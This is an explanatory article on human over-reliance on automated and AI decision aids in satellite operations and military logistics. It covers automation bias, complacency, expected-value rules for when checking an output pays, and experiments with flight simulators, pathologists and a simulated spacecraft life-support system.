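# Over-reliance on AI output in satellite operations and military logistics

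## What over-reliance on AI output is and when checking pays

Over-reliance on AI output means acting on it more readily than its accuracy and the stakes justify. The problem arises wherever people make decisions with advice from software, and it comes up daily in satellite operations and military logistics. People in both fields look after more machines than they can inspect by hand, and they now use software to flag faults, predict failures and draft plans.

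For example, an anomaly detector might flag a warm satellite battery and report a stuck heater as the likely cause. The engineer on shift could accept the report and switch the heater off, or could first look at the raw temperature readings, compare a second sensor on the same battery, and check whether the battery has been charging harder than usual, which would warm it without any fault.

A supply officer faces a similar choice when a forecast lists a helicopter's fuel pump as likely to fail within thirty flying hours. The officer could order a new pump at once or check first. Ten minutes with the maintenance log would show whether a mechanic replaced the pump last month, and a call to the hangar would show whether anyone has noticed a drop in fuel pressure.

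Both people also have to decide whether to check when no message prompts them to. The engineer could look at a satellite that raised no alert, and the officer could have someone inspect a pump that the forecast rates as healthy.

### The terms

The engineer works from telemetry, which is measurements of a satellite's state, such as temperatures and voltages, sent to the ground. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), a comparison of fault detectors on European Space Agency data, reports that a spacecraft has thousands of telemetry channels and that many monitoring systems still use alarms that go off when a value crosses a fixed limit. A detector that learns from past telemetry instead responds to novelties, which are data that differ from the data it learned from. An anomaly is a novelty that signals a real problem, but many novelties are harmless. An alert without a real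 problem is a false alarm.

The officer's forecast is part of predictive maintenance, which means servicing or replacing parts when data suggest they will soon fail rather than on a fixed schedule. The detector and the forecast are both decision-support systems, which are software that offers information or recommendations a person may accept or reject.

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated output in place of seeking and weighing other information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two kinds of mistake it causes. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as when the engineer shuts off a healthy heater. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation raised no alert. Their example is the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the software failed to distinguish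 a white trailer from a bright sky and the driver was watching a film.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system, or the data behind it, less often than the task requires. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The definition needs a standard for how often an operator should check, because otherwise someone who checks rarely on a task that needs few checks would count as complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to provide this standard for a flight simulation by calculating the best schedule for checking the automated task.

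People also err in the other direction, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting automated advice that is correct or at least better than their own judgement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pairing to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who treated misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures. Military researchers currently put more weight on automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, explains that this is because AI errors now tend to look like plausible answers and seldom like obvious failures. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a tool as much as its accuracy in the situation warrants.

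Many experimenters define over-reliance more simply, as accepting an incorrect output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does so, and *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives this as the core of the usual definition. Such cases are easy to count, but whether a decision counts as over-reliance then depends partly on luck. If a forecast for a cheap part is right 99 times in 100, an officer who follows it has acted reasonably even when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects that the definition of appropriate reliance in this research lacks statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It instead separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person can tell good advice from bad, and measures the loss from each against how well a rational decision-maker would do on the same task. The distinction matters in practice because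 an engineer who accepts too many alerts needs a different threshold, while one who accepts a sensible number but picks the wrong ones needs better evidence.

Tool validation and output checks are easy to confuse. Tool validation tests whether an AI tool performs well enough for its intended use, before and during that use. An output check compares one AI output with independent evidence before anyone acts on it. Validation may show that a detector catches nine in ten real faults, but it cannot show whether a particular battery alert is real, which a second sensor on the battery might. Checking alerts does not reveal faults that raised no alert. Finding those requires validation or examining data that raised no alert.

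Some tools make their output easy to check. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) describes SpaceHMchat, a chat assistant that gives the readings behind its verdicts on power telemetry. One verdict lists a current of 2.226 amperes, which an engineer can look up, and an allowable charging range of 0 to 3.5.

### Why most alerts are false and most silence is safe

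This example is invented but typical of searches for rare faults. A team divides its telemetry into 10,000 time windows, 10 of which contain real faults. Its detector catches 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy windows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window holds a real fault | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Window is healthy | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Share holding a real fault | about 8% | about 0.01% | 0.1% |

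The detector raises about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real, so about eleven in twelve are false even though it catches nine faults in ten. This happens because faults are rare, and 1% of the many healthy windows is far more than 90% of the few faulty ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 windows held faults, the same detector would raise 900 true alerts and 90 false ones, and about 91% of its alerts would be real. To make even half the alerts real at the original fault rate, the team would have to cut false alarms to about one-eleventh of their current number. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* made the same argument about cars in 1997. Collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate.

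There is more than a one-in-three chance that the first dozen alerts an engineer sees are all false. An engineer who checks a window with no alert will almost always find a healthy satellite, and would check thousands of these windows before finding the hidden fault. Engineers therefore learn from experience to dismiss alerts and to assume the satellite is healthy when there are none.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, observed this in four laboratory experiments in which 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. A warning system judged containers of product, and participants decided which ones to send back for rework while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. In every group, the system flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. Only the number of bad containers differed between groups,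 so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. Where only 10% of alarms were true, they came to act on about 16% of them. Participants trusted silence much more. In the three groups where silence was most reliable, every participant trusted it completely by the second half, although in one of those groups about one in seven containers that raised no alarm was bad.

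Manzey and colleagues point out that when most alarms are false and nobody can check them, ignoring them all is rational in the narrow sense that it produces the most correct decisions. It is still a bad policy for safety, because a missed fault in a plant or an aircraft usually does far more harm than a needless response.

The second experiment added a check that took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer, and this nearly eliminated the ignoring of alarms. Even in the 10% group, where nine alarms in ten were false, participants checked most alarms and made the correct decision on 98% of them. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in the third experiment changed little. Adding another task in the fourth experiment had a larger effect, and 3 of the 12 participants in the 10% group went back to ignoring more than nine alarms in ten. Participants also checked fewer silent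 containers. Where silence was right 93% of the time, they checked about 40% of silent containers in the second experiment and about 9% under the heavier load.

The participants were paid volunteers in a simulation, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a control room, though the direction of the effects probably will.

### When a check pays

Suppose a person would act on an output without checking it. With probability p the output is wrong. A check would find the error with probability d, and finding it would avoid a loss L. On average, then, the check saves p × d × L. If the check costs c, it is worth doing when

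p × d × L > c

With a perfect check, d equals 1 and the rule becomes the standard cost-loss model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses that model to decide which outputs to send for review. If the probability of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

To apply the rule to the invented detector, suppose a missed fault costs €2 million and a check finds an error half the time. For a silent window, p is about 1 in 9,890, so a check is worth at most about €100. A manual review at €200 a window would lose money, but an automatic comparison with a second sensor, at a few cents a window, would be worth far more than it costs.

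The value of checking an alert depends on what the engineer would otherwise do. An engineer who habitually dismisses alerts is wrong about 8% of the time, and each mistake costs €2 million, so a check is worth up to about €83,000. An engineer who habitually acts on them by switching to a backup unit, which costs €5,000 in lost service, is wrong about 92% of the time, so a check is worth up to about €2,300. Experience teaches engineers both to trust the system when it raises no alert and to dismiss the alerts it does raise, but here the first habit is mostly sound and the second is very expensive. Even with no check available, acting on every alert would waste about €500,000 over the 10,000 windows, while ignoring every alert would cost €18 million.

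*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) gives a general rule for when to trust, ignore or check an AI answer. Let ρ be the chance that the answer is right, V the value of a right answer, D the damage from a wrong one, and c the cost of a check. Checking is at least as good as ignoring when ρ ≥ c/V, and at least as good as trusting when ρ ≤ 1 − c/D. Suppose a correct forecast is worth €1,000 to a supply officer, a wrong one does €3,000 of damage, and a check costs €300. The officer should then ignore forecasts that are right less than 30% of the time, trust those that are right more than 90% of the time, and check everything in between. As checks become more expensive, this middle range narrows. Above €750 checking is never the best option, and the officer should either trust or ignore the forecast.

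People sometimes check when it doesn't pay. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a wrong decision scored four points less than a right one, so checking an alarm that was 90% likely to be false gained 0.4 points on average. Participants checked anyway, though they could have earned roughly 1.1 points by spending the eight seconds a check took on the ordering task. The researchers call this over-checking and suggest that people may dread a miss more than a false alarm even when both carry the same penalty. That greater concern about misses would often be justified in a real control room.

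People over-rely on AI less, however, when checking its answers takes less effort or correct answers earn more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI over five studies. Explanations of the AI's answer did not reduce over-reliance when the maze was easy. They did when the maze was hard, because following the explanation then took much less effort than solving the maze alone. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected an AI's wrong labels less often when a correction took extra effort.

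Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable feature of human thought. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* holds that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These positions are closer than they seem, because telling an engineer to be careful does not change p, d, L or c, whereas putting the second sensor's reading on the same screen lowers c.

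### How reasonable reliance turns into over-reliance

When p × d × L is less than c, it is sensible to rely on the output without checking it, even if the output sometimes turns out to be wrong. This becomes over-reliance when the values used in that comparison are wrong, or when they change and nobody notices.

The accuracy figure from validation is an average over the test data. A helicopter unit that moves from a temperate base to a desert may face a much higher p from the same forecasting tool. The change is harder to notice when the tool has usually been right. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The rule partly justifies their behavior, since a low p makes each check less worthwhile. But it doesn't justify leaving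 p unchanged once contrary evidence has arrived, because weighing evidence they already have takes very little effort. Kahn and colleagues describe the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those who relied on the system accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and preferred the unlikely theory that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

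A check can also be worth less than it appears. If the engineer confirms a temperature alert by plotting data from the same sensor that triggered it, a broken sensor will produce the same spike on the plot. Here d is close to zero, and the check only makes the engineer more confident.

The loss L from an unchecked error can be larger for an institution than for the worker who does the checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this case. In its illustration, a worker who spends effort s on checking finds an error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α sets how quickly effort pays off. If α is 1 and the expected loss from leaving an output unchecked, p × L, is 2 units to the worker and 8 to the institution, the worker does best with half a unit of effort, which finds half the errors. The institution would want one and a half units, which would find three quarters. The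 institution therefore ends up with over-reliance even though the worker has correctly calculated how much checking is worthwhile for them.

The gap widens when many people share a tool. *AI-Augmented Research* notes that all readers of the same AI summary see the same answer, and so the same error. A supply officer who orders an unneeded pump wastes the price of one pump. If forty depots follow the same forecast, they may empty the warehouse, and no officer's estimate of L will have included that loss.

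## The flight simulator experiments that measured automation bias

Psychologists first measured how people check automated output in simulated cockpits. By the 1990s, airliner computers planned fuel-efficient routes, checked for faults and gave crews instructions for handling them. Researchers working with NASA wanted to know whether crews still monitored the instruments themselves. The automation in these experiments was far simpler than today's AI, but AI researchers still use the definitions of omission and commission errors from this work.

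### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the method and the counts. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge returned to normal on its own after ten seconds, so a student who looked too late missed the event.

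Half of the students also had an automated aid, a panel that announced events and recommended a response. The other half worked from the instruments alone. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed twelve times over the 100 events in a session. In six cases it gave no message when the student needed to act, which made an omission error possible. In the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted, which made a commission error possible.

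| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not announce (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False directives followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
| Correct responses where the aid worked (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The trade publication Aviation Today gives the same three error percentages in its account of the 1999 paper. Only one student in the aided group followed none of the six false directives, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

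Both groups faced the same six unannounced events on the same instruments. The unaided students caught 97% of them, so the events were easy to see for anyone looking. The aided students caught 59%, and their session differed only in that a panel announced most of the other events. This is good evidence that the aid made people less watchful.

Skitka does not compare commission errors between the groups because students without an aid could not receive a false directive. The totals still allow a rough comparison. Unaided students responded correctly to 83.7 events, including 71.9 of the 88 where the aid worked for the other group. That leaves 11.8 correct responses to the remaining 12 events, so unaided students were almost always right where the aid misled the other group.

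The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed, so the experiment does not show that it did harm on balance. If students behaved the same way on each kind of event, the aid would stop producing a net gain in correct responses once it failed on about 20% of events. This estimate weights all errors equally. In a control room, one missed battery fault could outweigh many routine responses, and the aid would then do net harm at a much lower failure rate.

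Overrating the aid does not explain the students' over-reliance either. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students guessed 81% on average. Students who thought it gave bad directives more often made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), so distrust helped somewhat, but the group as a whole still followed most of the false directives.

### Professional pilots and a false engine fire

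In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays, because students earning course credit may not care much about a simulated gauge. Aviation Today describes one scenario, on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in which the system that reports engine trouble falsely reported a fire. Although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

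The same pilots had not followed the right procedure, but their answers to a questionnaire afterwards showed that they knew it. They answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot could therefore sincerely report having confirmed the fire, so investigators should give little weight to an operator's later account of whether they checked.

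The researchers tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back through the data, and it may simply mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

### Steady automation and missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how the consistency of automation's reliability affects people's ability to detect its failures. Forty people took part in two experiments on a flight simulation with three tasks. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the software missed. The software's reliability stayed the same throughout for some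 participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose software varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. The software caught 14 of them at high reliability and 9 at low reliability. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to notice the problem on the gauge. The group with variable reliability was soon catching more than 80% of these failures, while the group with constant reliability continued to catch few. In the last twenty minutes the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group improved but never matched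 the other group.

Within the constant group, people whose software missed seven of sixteen malfunctions monitored it no better than people whose software missed two. This is hard to reconcile with a purely economic account of checking. The chance p that an output was wrong was three and a half times as high for the people with the worse software, so a check was worth that much more to them. The subgroups were small, so a modest difference could have escaped notice, but a strong response to p should have shown up.

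The researchers had expected constancy to matter because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's theory of premature cognitive commitment. Under this theory, people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and similar encounters later reinforce that view. Software that always behaves the same way gives them no reason to revise it, even if the software is poor.

### Why people stop checking

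The 1993 paper also reports that when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the software's reliability made no difference. This suggests that people look less at an automated task because other tasks need their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* builds on such findings and treats attention as central to both complacency and automation bias.

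Skitka's data fit this explanation less well. If the aid had freed attention for the joystick task, the aided students should have tracked the target better than the unaided students, but they did not. The two groups also rated the session as equally difficult and reported equal effort. The aid led students to watch the gauges less, with no visible gain elsewhere.

Mosier and colleagues stress mental shortcuts, in which people use the automated message as a "heuristic replacement" for looking for information and thinking it through. Skitka distinguishes acting on the message without looking at anything else from looking at the other evidence and discounting it because the computer disagrees. Displaying the second sensor next to the alert would help the engineer who never looks, but would do much less for one who looks and sides with the computer.

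Another explanation is shared responsibility. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, and Aviation Today's article on the research suggests that working with a computer can have the same effect. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered that question after the session, so students who had relied on the aid may have described it that way because they had relied on it.

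A second experiment in Skitka's report tested whether adding another person helps. It had 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs, and both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments. Participants missed 31% of unannounced events on average, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people watched independently and each missed 31%, the pair would miss only about 10%. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, which probably took some of their attention, but real second operators have other work too.

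The same experiment tried three other remedies:

- The word "Verify" next to every directive had no effect.
- Telling students that they must verify directives did not significantly reduce errors.
- Teaching students about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, cut the number of false directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6. It did nothing for omission errors.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training cannot prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means eliminate, since the trained students still followed 43% of false directives. But a short explanation reduced these errors by a third, which is worthwhile.

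None of these explanations covers how hard it is to check an output. Researchers call this verification complexity, meaning the amount of information a person must find and hold in mind together to confirm the output. It was close to zero in the simulators, where one glance at a gauge was enough, so it cannot explain the errors there, but it may explain errors elsewhere. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have also found automation bias in people with only one task, where nothing competes for attention, and that the difficulty of verifying the output may be a cause.

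A satellite engineer can face both situations. Confirming that a battery is warm takes one look at another sensor. Confirming that a stuck heater is the cause requires comparing the heater current, the charging rate and the satellite's recent exposure to sunlight. Even on a quiet shift, an engineer could accept the second claim without testing it because the test is hard work. Reducing the engineer's other tasks would do little to prevent that.

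### The optimal-checking objection

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for safety investigators, quotes their complaint that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". They argued that a missed signal does not show how well someone was monitoring. A person with several tasks has to look away from each of them at times, and will miss some signals even if they divide their attention perfectly. Researchers can call an operator complacent only if they know the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often.

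If a malfunction lasts ten seconds and an operator checks the gauges every fifteen, the operator will catch about two malfunctions in three. An operator with that detection rate may be monitoring as well as the other tasks allow, or may be checking too little because a ten-second interval was possible without neglecting those tasks.

The objection is correct about detection rates alone, but other comparisons in the experiments partly answer it. In the 1992 report, the group with variable automation caught far more failures, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the tracking or fuel tasks. In Skitka's experiment, the unaided students caught 97% of the unannounced events and tracked the target as well as the aided students did. In both cases, people with the same tasks watched more closely without doing measurably worse on the rest of their work.

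*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses the objection by applying its calculated checking schedule to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently than the others, which supports the original finding that they monitored poorly. But their checking became more efficient over time, which undermines the idea that they grew lax as they came to trust the software. The paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor monitoring.

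*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis, compared people using a decision aid with the statistically best way of combining the aid's judgement with their own. People fell well short of this benchmark however the aid presented its judgement. They performed better with more reliable aids, but they came closest to the benchmark when the aid was only 60% reliable and fell further short at 85% and 96%.

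### Experts and present-day AI

These results are decades old, and most of the participants were not professionals. Later trials have tested soldiers and people diagnosing spacecraft faults, but the evidence on whether expertise protects people from automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to interpret data or make decisions. Even studies of similar tools, which suggest one answer for the user to accept or reject, reach different conclusions about whether experts show the bias at all. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute such contradictions to poorly described tasks, tasks without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users. Given those gaps, the 41% and 65% from Skitka's students are not reliable estimates for hospitals or control rooms.

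Rosbach and colleagues tested the AI's intended users, recruiting 28 people who work with pathology samples. Of these, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over fifteen years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, while seeing an AI's estimate. In each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working image detector, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test.

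The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%.

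The 7% can't be compared directly with the students' 65% because the two rates have different denominators. The 7% includes all the estimates where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Counted the same way, over all 100 events, the students' commission errors come to about 4%. The AI made substantial errors on about half of the images, or about 280 estimates. If its accurate half fell on the right side of the line, participants followed it into error in at least 38 of those 280 cases (14%), and possibly many more. Some of the 38 errors might have happened without the AI, but nobody made the estimates twice unaided, which would have shown how often people change their own minds.

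The experiment also showed partial reliance, which the flight simulators could not, because a student there either obeyed a directive or did not. Participants' final estimate was roughly 0.55 times their own earlier estimate plus 0.44 times the AI's. A pathologist who first thought 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 29%, across the threshold, without accepting the AI's figure. A supply officer who adjusts a planned order towards a forecast could make the same kind of error.

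Blending is not irrational in itself, and Rosbach and colleagues cite work that recommends giving good independent advice about half the weight. But participants also moved towards the AI when it was wrong, though less strongly. They gave its estimate more weight under the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41). They crossed the line wrongly in 19 cases in each condition, but their average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 points under the countdown.

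More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but they still relied on it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), participants averaged about 0.5, and the predicted score was about 0.18 lower for those with more than fifteen years' experience than for those with less than five. Participants who had been confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who felt confident while using it relied on it more, so an expert's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is poor evidence that they have checked it.

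## Experiments in which people diagnose spacecraft faults with an automated aid

Diagnosing a fault takes more checking than catching a wrong message in the flight simulators, where one glance was enough. Several faults can set off the same alarm, and operators need a combination of readings to tell them apart. Dietrich Manzey, who also led the chemical-plant alarm experiments, studied this harder kind of checking with colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology. They gave engineering students a simulated spacecraft and an automated aid that named each fault, and recorded which readings the students opened before accepting its answer.

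### The simulated life-support system

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a task called AutoCAMS 2.0, in which an operator supervises the life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system normally keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range on its own. Occasionally the oxygen or nitrogen supply fails in one of nine ways, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve or a broken sensor. A red master alarm comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected supply by hand. If the order was wrong, the alarm stays on and the operator has to continue controlling the supply by hand.

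The aid displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. The operator can accept the diagnosis at once or first check tank levels, flow rates and history graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds, so the computer logs what the operator opened and when. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a communication icon that pops up about twice a minute.

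Students spent more than four hours learning the system and the symptoms of each fault, and had to pass a test. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

### How the researchers score complacency

For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings an operator needs to confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt. Simple faults need two readings and moderately complex ones three or four. The hardest need two readings and two control actions, because the operator can tell the possible causes apart only by seeing how the system responds to those actions. The score is the share of these steps that the operator completed between the alarm and the first repair order. Complacency is the share the operator skipped, so an operator who opens three of four necessary readings has a complacency of 25%.

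Moray and Inagaki had objected that nobody can call an operator complacent without a standard for proper checking. This method supplies one, but the standard covers only the evidence needed to settle a diagnosis. Whether gathering all that evidence is worth the time depends on how often the aid is wrong and what else needs the operator's attention.

The scores also depend on which readings the researchers count. In one early experiment they counted every reading that was relevant to a diagnosis, and students opened about 60% of them. In 2012 they counted only the strictly necessary ones, and students opened about 93%. Part of the gap comes from the shorter list, so the second group was not necessarily more careful.

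### Letting trainees meet the aid's errors

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a training method on 24 people. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses while they were learning to use it, and the others were only told that it could make mistakes. The first group checked more thoroughly afterwards, but still did not check everything. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is about five people, too few to show reliably whether the training reduced these errors as well as the complacency behind them.

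The training also had a narrow effect, since trainees who had met wrong diagnoses did not check the system more often when the aid raised no alarm. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) therefore tested training with missed faults instead. During practice, half of the students met two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and the experimenter gave them feedback on what they had detected. The other half practised with an aid that detected every fault. Both groups received the same warning that the aid could fail. The analysis covers 23 students.

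In the test, the aid twice failed to raise an alarm. The first time, 80% of the students who had only received the warning missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The trained students had also opened about a third more readings per minute in the quiet periods before faults. The first missed alarm taught the untrained students what the others had learned in practice. The second time, 22% of the untrained students and 18% of the trained students missed the fault.

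The aid diagnosed the first nine faults in the test correctly and the last one wrongly, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Training with missed alarms made no difference to this figure. On the first nine faults, the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant readings, while those who caught it opened 89%.

The two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the function that failed but keep trusting the rest of the tool. A satellite team that hides a fault from its detector in an exercise teaches engineers to check telemetry that has raised no alarm. To teach them to question the tool's diagnoses, the team would have to run an exercise in which the tool names the wrong cause.

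### How much the aid does by itself

The first experiment in the 2012 paper divided 56 students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, and the third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth had an aid that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly across three 40-minute blocks, then gave one wrong diagnosis.

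Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed its incorrect diagnosis. The counts in the three aided groups were 6, 7 and 5, so the amount of automation made no visible difference. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The aid was still useful on balance. Aided students ordered the right repair first time for nearly all the other faults, compared with about 91% for unaided students, and reported a lower workload. Per student, the aid led to about 1.6 more correct diagnoses over 18 faults and about 0.36 fewer on the nineteenth, which it misdiagnosed. If those rates held and all errors were equally serious, the aid would stop producing a net gain once about 20% of its diagnoses were wrong, about the same as for the aid in Skitka's flight simulator. The real break-even point is probably higher, because people check more carefully after seeing an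 error.

Students using the most automated aid confirmed diagnoses in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two groups, though all three received the same diagnoses. On the hardest faults, they opened the readings but tended to skip the control actions needed for a full check. When the researchers removed the aid in the last block, students who had been doing the manual work got better at keeping oxygen in range, but those whose aid had done it for them did not.

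Other experiments found that more automation leads to more errors when the advice is wrong. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Wrong information hurt performance with both aids tested, but more so when the aid also recommended a response. A 2007 study of command-and-control decisions found the largest losses where the aid recommended one specific option. With only 14 students in each group, the Berlin experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

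A wrong answer from an aid also seems to harm performance more than losing the aid. In another experiment with a simulated environmental control system, an aid worked perfectly for several trials and then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. People slowed down in both cases, but the wrong answer reduced their accuracy far more. The students in Berlin diagnosed faults as accurately after losing the aid as they had before using it.

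### Opening the data without using it

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. The other 7 had stopped checking before opening them all. The readings clearly contradicted the aid, and the students had passed a test on what the readings meant.

According to the log, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent the same time per reading as they had when the aid was right. They would probably have hesitated if they had noticed the conflict and then sided with the computer. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students kept clicking on the readings but had stopped paying attention to the values.

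A second experiment tested this on 88 students, all using the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the student then had to report which readings they had opened and what those readings showed. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported the results of this experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

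Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower. Only one student knew about all the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

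Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 had trouble recalling the readings. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because these students had just been surprised and surprising values are easier to remember. A student might also have noticed the low flow and misremembered it after deciding. But the false memories all agreed with the aid, as did those of the airline pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire. This fits the idea that the students saw what the diagnosis had led them to expect.

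In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, d is the probability that the check finds the error. These results mean that d depends on the person's attention as well as on the data. After 18 checks that confirmed the aid's answer, opening a reading can become a formality. An audit that counted opened readings would have rated 11 of the 18 students in the first experiment as fully diligent.

### What one early error does

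The second experiment also varied what students saw before the critical error. Half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some students then saw 5 correct diagnoses before the critical error and others saw 20.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
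| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

An early error cut the rate by about three quarters. A longer run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, which is surprising if people grow careless with good experience. But runs of 5 and 20 diagnoses are both short compared with months of daily use.

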